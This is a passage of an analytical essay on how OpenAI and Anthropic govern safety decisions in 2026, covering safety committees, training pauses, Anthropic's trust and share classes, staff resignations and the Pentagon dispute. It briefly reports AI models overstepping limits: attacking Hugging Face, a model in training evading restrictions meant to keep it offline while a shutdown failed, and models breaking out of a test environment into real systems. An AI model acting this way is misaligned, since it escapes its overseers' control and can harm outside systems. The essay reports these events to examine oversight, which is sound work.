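|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends release, more tests or more safeguards | The chief executive or his delegate |
| Chief executive or delegate | Approves or refuses release | The committee and the nonprofit's board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Demands information and safeguards; halts release | In practice, the nonprofit's board, which could change its members or, after notice to California, its powers |
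| Nonprofit's board | Reverses decisions; replaces the corporation's directors | A court, if an attorney general sues |

An attorney general can ask questions and go to court, but cannot simply order OpenAI to withhold a model under these conditions.

Under the framework, which is six months older than the agreement with the attorneys general, the committee reviews decisions and the full board reverses them. The agreement lets the committee halt a release itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to comply with Californian and European law, still refers readers to the older procedure. The agreement would probably prevail in a dispute, but OpenAI's staff are more likely to follow the older procedure from day to day.

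It is also unclear whether OpenAI must wait for the committee's consent. If the committee has a right of approval, a launch cannot go ahead until it consents. If it has only a right of review, a launch goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, and part-time directors who oversee frequent releases will sometimes object too late. The contract between the nonprofit and the corporation should settle this, but the memorandum requires OpenAI to give it only to Bonta, not to the public.

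OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The committee's power to halt a model that meets the thresholds is useful because a competitor's release can make those thresholds easier to meet.

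### What stopped in 2026

The framework has a stricter rule for models at the highest level of danger, called "Critical". OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. No model had reached that level when OpenAI wrote the rule, but in August 2026 the company concluded that Astra might have reached it in cybersecurity.

That summer, OpenAI had already suspended staff access to another model, which it had trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

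The first of the two larger pauses became public on 18 August, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, and much of the research involving Astra had to wait for more secure computing environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays.

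EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman presented the pause as OpenAI keeping its commitment to step in when its models' abilities outran its safety work. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said that teams would have to wait as long as it took to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. These executives explained the decision, but the public accounts don't identify who made it or mention any order from the committee.

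On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards for its release. This is compatible with the halt rule, which applies only until adequate safeguards exist. But OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. It was rewriting the whole framework at the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

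The second pause began on 20 September, when a model in training got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. An automatic shutdown failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after they received the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Staff therefore had the authority to stop the run and a rule for when to do so, but they apparently acted late.

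OpenAI then extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any work in which those models used tools. It lifted the pause on 1 October. The company again announced a collective decision without naming the person or body responsible. In its written safety argument for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A committee reviewing such an argument would need enough technical knowledge to doubt that assumption. Kolter, the chair, probably has that knowledge, but this does not ensure that he sees the details of each run.

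OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

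This is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety staff could win a delay after the company placed them under its research leadership. It also counts against the prediction that a company in a race will give safety researchers money but not time. But the circumstances were unusually favourable to a delay. OpenAI had already paused training, and Brockman was due at the White House the next day for a meeting of AI executives with President Trump. Releasing a model that the company's own researchers distrusted would also have been bad for business that week. In WBOI's interview *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner called the extra time a good decision, but asked whether the public could trust companies to judge the risks with a competitor close behind.

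In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new rules. A model now passes through three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. It needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. A central system can also cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This addresses part of what went wrong in September, but someone still has to give the order.

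Reviewing a model before employees use it is an improvement, because a model can do harm long before customers see it. The committee's role in these reviews is less clear, since OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This may just be loose drafting, and the approval right may apply to every important decision. Read literally, however, the wording allows a model to advance without either body reviewing it.

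As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has ever stopped a release or a training run. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether it had, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. It may have acted in private, or executives may have delayed models because they expected it to object. But the public record would look the same if the committee had always agreed with management.

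### A stronger check or the same people

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He was nearly right, but the nonprofit's board did try in November 2023 and lost within five days. Its failure supports his doubts about the nonprofit's strength, though the attempt shows that directors can be willing to act.

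His criticism is stronger because the same people sit on both boards. When the new corporation began, every member of the Safety and Security Committee except Kolter was also a director of the corporation. If the committee's four members decide by majority, Kolter needs the votes of two colleagues who have also approved the corporation's plans and budgets. The attorneys general required the nonprofit to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't serve on the corporation's board, and gave it a year to comply. On a nonprofit board of eight, six directors could still serve on both boards.

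Supporters of the arrangement can reply that directors who serve on both boards know the business better, and that on safety the law gives them the same duty in both roles. But a legal duty doesn't stop people from defending a plan they have already approved. OpenAI must also train the directors every year to put the mission first, though the corporation's own compliance officer provides that training, with outside lawyers. Route Fifty reports that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence.

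The foundation is one of the corporation's largest shareholders, which creates another conflict, even for directors with no stake of their own. If a long delay cut the corporation's value by 5 percent, the foundation would lose about $6.5 billion that it could have spent on charity. A director might reasonably count that as a loss to the mission, which makes the duty to ignore shareholders' profits hard to apply.

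Still, Bonta and Jennings stopped OpenAI from removing the nonprofit's control, which neither the former employees nor Musk could have done alone. They also gave Kolter outside support that the directors of 2023 lacked. If executives tried to take away the Safety and Security Committee's powers, they would have to tell Bonta first. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without his consent, and disputes under it go to a court in San Francisco. Bonta's office can also meet senior managers every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year, but the memorandum arranges no such meetings with the Safety and Security Committee.

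The officials therefore achieved something substantial by making the committee harder to abolish, but they could not make its members willing to disagree with management. Overlapping membership makes disagreement less likely, especially when the evidence is disputed and a delay would be expensive. The committee would be in a much better position to stop a release if OpenAI's researchers had already objected, as they did to GPT-6.1 Astra. Blocking one model is also easier than replacing a chief executive, since the directors don't need to find new staff or computers.

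The committee's authority is least certain during training. The memorandum lets it oversee how OpenAI develops models and require safeguards "up to and including halting the release". Bonta could argue that this also covers a pause in training, but the wording is not explicit. Both large pauses in 2026 involved models OpenAI was still training or testing, and the attack on Hugging Face came from models not yet on sale.

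## Anthropic's trust and its dissenting staff

Some of the people most likely to have sided with OpenAI's directors in November 2023 had left almost three years earlier. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, resigned at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, and several colleagues left around the same time, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. They were worried about safety, but some of them were also among OpenAI's best model builders. Dario Amodei had overseen GPT-3, then the company's largest language model.

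Amodei has denied that the group left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He says they had their own idea of how to develop AI carefully, and that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive. In Hirschman's terms, they chose exit over voice, and the worried researchers who stayed at OpenAI had fewer allies in later disputes. Some of those researchers eventually followed, including Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning in May 2024.

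A faction that becomes a company has to ask investors, rather than sceptical colleagues, for computing power. Anthropic's founders expected investors to press for profit at some point, and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to resist that pressure.

### How the trust chooses directors

The trust has five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company changed its charter when it closed a funding round in May 2023, creating a class of stock, Class T, that only the trust holds. The stock pays nothing, but it lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors.

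*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) notes that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to choose directors willing to do it. The trustees can advise the board, and Anthropic must notify them before certain major steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

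The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. Under the charter, the trust would be able to elect a majority of the board by 24 May 2027, or eight months after the directors determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. In 2024 the trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran a data company. It chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and in April 2026 its choices filled four of the seven seats.

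That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trustees had the legal right to a majority but did not use it. Six directors remained: three chosen by the trust, the two Amodeis, and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so for more than four months he would have prevailed in any dispute that set the trust's directors against the other three. He could not have broken a tie where he had a conflict of interest, such as a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him.

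Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, who left in 2024. In October 2026 there were four: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and a new member, the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI safety. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such trustees have a low E, because they depend on the company to tell them what its models can do.

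*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of management and investors, but a trustee who can move straight into management is less independent than one who cannot, so a waiting period would help. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company in the hope of a job.

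### Who can overrule the trust

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the papers for its sale of shares to the public. The shares were trading by 27 November, when the chief financial officer sold 830,000 of them for about $75 million, going by Rao (2026), in *SEC Form 4*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | What they vote on | Economic rights |
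|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | General matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

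The founders' single Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent however many shares Anthropic sells. It lets them choose the directors the trust doesn't. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the votes attached to their shares.

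The trust is meant to restrain management, but its power has also allowed a member of management to help nominate directors. Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust still elects its own directors.

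The trust's weakest point has always been the rules for changing it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, lists three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. A supermajority of stockholders can also act without the trustees, as a "failsafe" against them. The required supermajority grows over time, but Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large it was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the offering, argues that a trust its stockholders can rewrite may have no real power over them. Whether the trust has real power depends on who holds the shares and how large the supermajority must be. Outsiders could not check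 either until Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its offering papers.

thezvi reads those papers as letting the founders and the employees together overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their directors' decision, but Anthropic's founders and staff could defeat their trustees by voting, and nobody would have to leave. That protects the company from a rash or captured trust. But it also removes the check when the founders and staff agree on something dangerous, and their agreement is the situation in which an independent check matters most.

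Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This probably favours people who care about the mission, though they may also be the people who trust the founders most. Employees lose the stock if they join a competitor. Hirschman worried that an organisation's most concerned members leave too easily, and this rule gives them a small reason to stay and vote. The reason would be stronger if the votes covered model releases.

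When most of the founders have gone, their special share and the employees' votes will disappear. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies have used to slow down hostile takeovers. The trust should be much stronger at that point. But Anthropic expects extremely powerful AI within a few years, so the founders are likely to still be in control for the decisions the trust was designed for.

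### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. If a model's abilities called for safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the company was to stop training more powerful models until those safeguards were in place.

In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. It would consider a delay mainly if it believed it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

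Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that promises by one company made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy and is married to Daniela Amodei, defended the change in a long online post. Anthropic also argued that no company could provide some of the safeguards alone, such as protecting a model's weights from the best-equipped foreign states. This is a fair point about security but a weaker reason for dropping the commitment to pause, since the old policy was written for the case in which Anthropic could not make a model safe.

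Little internal opposition to the change became public. Two weeks earlier, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, resigned with an open letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not tie his departure to the policy, so the letter is only weak evidence of a wider dispute.

Under the earlier version of the policy, the board had to consult the trustees before approving changes, but the trustees had no veto and their advice stayed private. The trust's directors also lacked the votes to block the change, because they became a majority only in April. They did not object in public.

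The episode supports the argument that competition decides what these companies do. The commitment to pause constrained Anthropic little in 2023, when its models were nowhere near the dangerous levels, and the company withdrew it as they came closer. Yet that same month Anthropic was still willing to risk large government contracts for some of its principles, in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

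### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a post on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The post drew more than 115 million views.

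According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researcher thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making this decision alone.

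Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, The Free Press Journal reported. But he feared that pressure to move quickly would lead teams to skip oversight steps. He also thought the industry was too paranoid about OpenAI and China and used that fear to justify pressing on. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he worked in pretraining, where he would not necessarily have seen how release decisions were made. His resignation therefore doesn't show much about whether Anthropic had broken any of its own rules, though it is good evidence of the mood among researchers.

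The offering papers, published seven weeks later, support the accusation that Anthropic is racing better than anything Coxon claimed to have witnessed. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic also warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, though this warning doesn't describe a plan to do so.

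Coxon had no obvious financial reason to criticise Anthropic. Its employees receive no stock until they have worked there for six months, and he left two months before that. He gave up equity he expected to receive, whereas Kokotajlo had put at risk equity he already owned. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which might gain if Anthropic suffered, but he had made the same accusation against OpenAI.

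The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He believed Anthropic was trying its best. The percentage is a personal guess rather than a measurement. His remark about the missing plan deserves more weight, because he runs the work that would produce one. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five goals by which the company judges itself, the first of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved.

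Hubinger could write this under his own name and keep his job, whereas the OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 did so anonymously. Until the summer of 2024, some of Anthropic's own severance agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company. By 2026 it apparently tolerated a good deal of open dissent. Criticism is easy to tolerate, though, if it changes nothing, and Hubinger did not ask Anthropic to stop.

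Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about Coxon, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". That summer it had paused some evaluations after its models broke out of a test environment and got into real computer systems. It responded more fully in the autumn, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and Anthropic agreed to admit embedded evaluators. But on thezvi's reading of the offering papers, Anthropic will not slow down alone, and Coxon had described researchers who reasoned the same way.

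### Does a careful company make the race safer?

Critics of Anthropic complain that nobody knows whether the trust works. The trustees have never publicly opposed management, and Anthropic regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment", according to a 2023 description from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Some legal scholars also warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", in which the guardians of a mission achieve the opposite of what they intended (Fortune, 2026). When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board chose its own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. A year later Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream there.

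The comparison is imperfect because Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's outright, while no single investor owns Anthropic. But the trust could provoke a similar reaction. If its directors shelved a finished model, the founders and staff might vote to change the trust, or they might leave for a less scrupulous competitor. OpenAI's directors faced the threat of staff leaving in 2023.

The other complaint is that if Anthropic is racing anyway, its worried researchers may be helping it race. Their presence makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit and reassures officials, and their work makes its models better products. Some early supporters also feel misled. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the first investors, believed after talks with Amodei that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. In March 2024, it released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced the frontier. People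 dispute whether Amodei made a promise or only described a plan, and this is hard to settle without a written commitment.

Defenders reply that only a company at the frontier has much influence over the others. The best evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* extends the argument to law. Anthropic was the only major developer that did not flatly reject SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill, and it supported SB 53. This made it harder for opponents to dismiss such rules as hostile to the industry. A leading developer can also give a credible warning when a model nearly causes a disaster, because it sees how people use its models and has a commercial reason not to exaggerate.

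Leicht doubts that Anthropic can keep all these roles. Officials who dislike its politics will discount its warnings, and its support may have had little effect on legislation. SB 1047 failed despite Anthropic's attempt at a compromise, and Leicht suspects that SB 53 would have passed without the company. Anthropic's example can also weaken competitors' commitments, since any rivals that copied its promise to pause can also follow it in withdrawing that promise. OpenAI's framework already allows for relaxing safeguards in response to a competitor.

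On balance, the defenders have a good case for the years up to 2024, when Anthropic gave its competitors something to imitate without giving up much itself. The case has been weaker since February 2026. A careful developer that will slow down only if everyone does has the same effect on the pace of the race as a careless one, unless it brings about a rule that slows everyone. Its safeguards may still be better, and that has some value.

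### What became of the founding faction

Anthropic still contains groups that want different things. Google and Amazon supply money and computing power but have no ordinary voting rights, so they bargain through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The trustees appoint board members and have no financial stake in the company. Employees have a say on a few questions, and the founders have a say on most of the others.

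Only the founders clearly count as a faction. They left OpenAI together and now vote one share together. Coxon resigned alone, and there is no public sign of an organised group behind Hubinger. The two men also don't fit the usual division between safety and commerce. Coxon, who built models, left because of the danger. Hubinger, who was in charge of alignment, agreed with him about the danger but not about whether working at Anthropic reduced it, and he stayed.

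Anthropic, which was founded by one faction, therefore still has internal disagreements but has so far had little organised opposition. For now the unitary-actor model fits Anthropic better than it fits OpenAI, partly because people who strongly disagreed with the founders had less reason to join. As a result, outsiders who want the company to slow down have no internal group to support against the leadership. But a large part of the reason staff give for carrying on is that competitors would not stop, and a rule binding every developer would remove that reason.

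## Military contracts: Google in 2018, Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, the same month Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, its leaders refused a demand from the American military, and many of their staff publicly supported them. At Google in 2018, by contrast, thousands of employees opposed their own leaders in a dispute over military work.

### Project Maven

News broke in March 2018 that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Employees wrote an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. By Belfield's count, 3,000 people signed in April. The total later reached about 4,000, nearly 5 percent of the workforce, and about a dozen people resigned.

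In June Google announced that it would let the contract expire. It also published AI Principles, in which it promised not to develop technology designed to cause harm or to enable surveillance that violated international norms, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google kept the right to do other work for the military, so the staff got only part of the ban they had asked for. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

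Giving up Maven cost Google little at first. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed they hoped for as much as $250 million a year. Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance also lasted only as long as its leadership wanted. The company removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, and that December the Pentagon announced that it would deploy Google's Gemini models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

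The protest did not stop Maven either. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now runs it as the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence. By 2026 analysts were using Claude within it to help identify possible targets, according to BBC sources cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Anthropic had therefore accepted the kind of work that Google's staff refused, and its dispute with the Pentagon was over two narrower uses.

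### Two limits and a deadline

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government users and awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract that July. In September, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from one of the company's court filings, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Amodei negotiated through the winter with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

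On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that Anthropic had until Friday evening to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes, or it would lose the contract. Officials said the Pentagon would also label the company a "supply chain risk" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic rejects latest Pentagon offer*). CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use* reports that officials were also considering using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

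He refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not companies, makes military decisions, but he thought AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases. He also said today's systems could not do either job safely and reliably. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's final offer came with legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. At 5:14 that afternoon Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut ties with it. The Decoder reports that the government had never before applied this label to an American firm.

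The contract was worth about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safeguards row*. The label was a much greater threat, and insiders told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that it could cost the company tens of billions of dollars in the coming years. Anthropic kept its two limits anyway, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. This counts against the view that profit decides everything, because a developer accepted a very expensive risk on principle and stayed at the frontier. It isn't a clean counterexample, though, because the refusal also had commercial benefits. Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store for the first time, according to Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*.

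### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was holding out, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter organised by people with no connection to any AI company. The signatories asked their leaders to refuse the military permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

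More than 200 people had signed the open letter when Axios published *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) on 27 February. By the next day, 573 current Google employees and 93 current OpenAI employees had signed, according to mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total eventually came close to a thousand. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that about half the signatories at an earlier stage had chosen to stay anonymous. Google had roughly 190,000 employees by then, so the 573 who signed were about 0.3 percent of its workforce, a far smaller share than in 2018.

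The signatories wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," and argued that this could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that refusing does a company 10 units of harm if its rival signs but only 2 if the rival also refuses, and that signing does 5 units of harm through lost trust among its staff. If q is the chance that the rival refuses, the expected harm from refusing is 10 − 8q, which is less than 5 only when q is above 0.625. A government can keep q low by negotiating with each company separately, and the signatories were trying to raise it with their letter.

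However, q depends on what the rival's leaders will do, and the signatories could speak only for themselves. xAI had already given in and signed a contract for classified work under the "all lawful purposes" standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026).

Altman told his staff on 27 February that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. The same day he announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes" but added technical safeguards. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, which soon leaked, Amodei called safeguards of this kind "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He was attacking a competitor, but he was right that a model cannot determine whether a person is supervising the weapon it helps to operate, or whether the data it analyses come from Americans. The Decoder's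 *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that OpenAI hastily updated the contract.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned over the deal. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, had left for Anthropic a few days earlier and praised its values, though he also wanted to return to hands-on research. Fortune (2026) reported that other employees of OpenAI and Google stayed in their jobs but filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit.

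In April, hundreds of AI researchers at Google signed another letter, according to its organisers. They asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Google nevertheless joined xAI and OpenAI in signing an agreement with the Pentagon.

### Attempts at a settlement

Amodei and Michael were still talking after the designation. On 4 March, the day the formal notice went out, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". The next day he announced that there was no active negotiation.

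The reports of these talks don't attribute their failure to Anthropic's researchers. They mention Amodei's memo, in which he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". Semafor wrote that the memo might hinder the talks, and that Anthropic's own investors had hampered them by failing to back the company.

Researchers may still have limited what Amodei could accept. After he refused the Pentagon's offer, several employees praised him in public. Trenton Bricken, who works on alignment, called the refusal a clear case of the company standing by its values. A weaker agreement a week later would have been hard to explain to them, especially when OpenAI was losing people over a similar agreement. In Amodei's account, Palantir had assumed that Anthropic's real problem was "some unhappy employees" and offered a filter that would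 placate them or hide the military's activities from them. Amodei rejected that description, but his account suggests that one of the Pentagon's main contractors saw the staff as the obstacle.

Axios reported that in late March "lots of people" at Anthropic or advising Amodei were urging him to try again for a deal. They believed the two sides had nearly agreed on terms that should have satisfied both. They seem to have disagreed with him about the negotiations, not the two limits.

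Officials were also divided. Some privately wanted Claude for warfare and cyber defence, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. Allison's picture of several players sharing the pieces fits the government here at least as well as the company.

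### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchasing | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal supply chains |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin sides with Anthropic | 8 April: three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
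| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction in force | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The government had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the record behind these actions "slim". She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. But the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude if it disliked the terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

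The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version after delivery. The majority ruled that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority did not require malicious intent.

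According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, on this reading the law could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government thinks it needs. The judges cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused the government's requests, even though Anthropic later resolved those problems. This could affect the balance of power inside other developers, because a commercial executive who wants Pentagon work now has a legal argument for overruling safety researchers who train models to refuse some requests.

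The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

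In the meantime the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from defence contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon said in October it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Hegseth's deadline had been the end of August, but sources told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in late September. This continued use is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was an urgent threat, though software as deeply embedded as Claude was in Maven takes time to remove.

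### The export controls of June 2026

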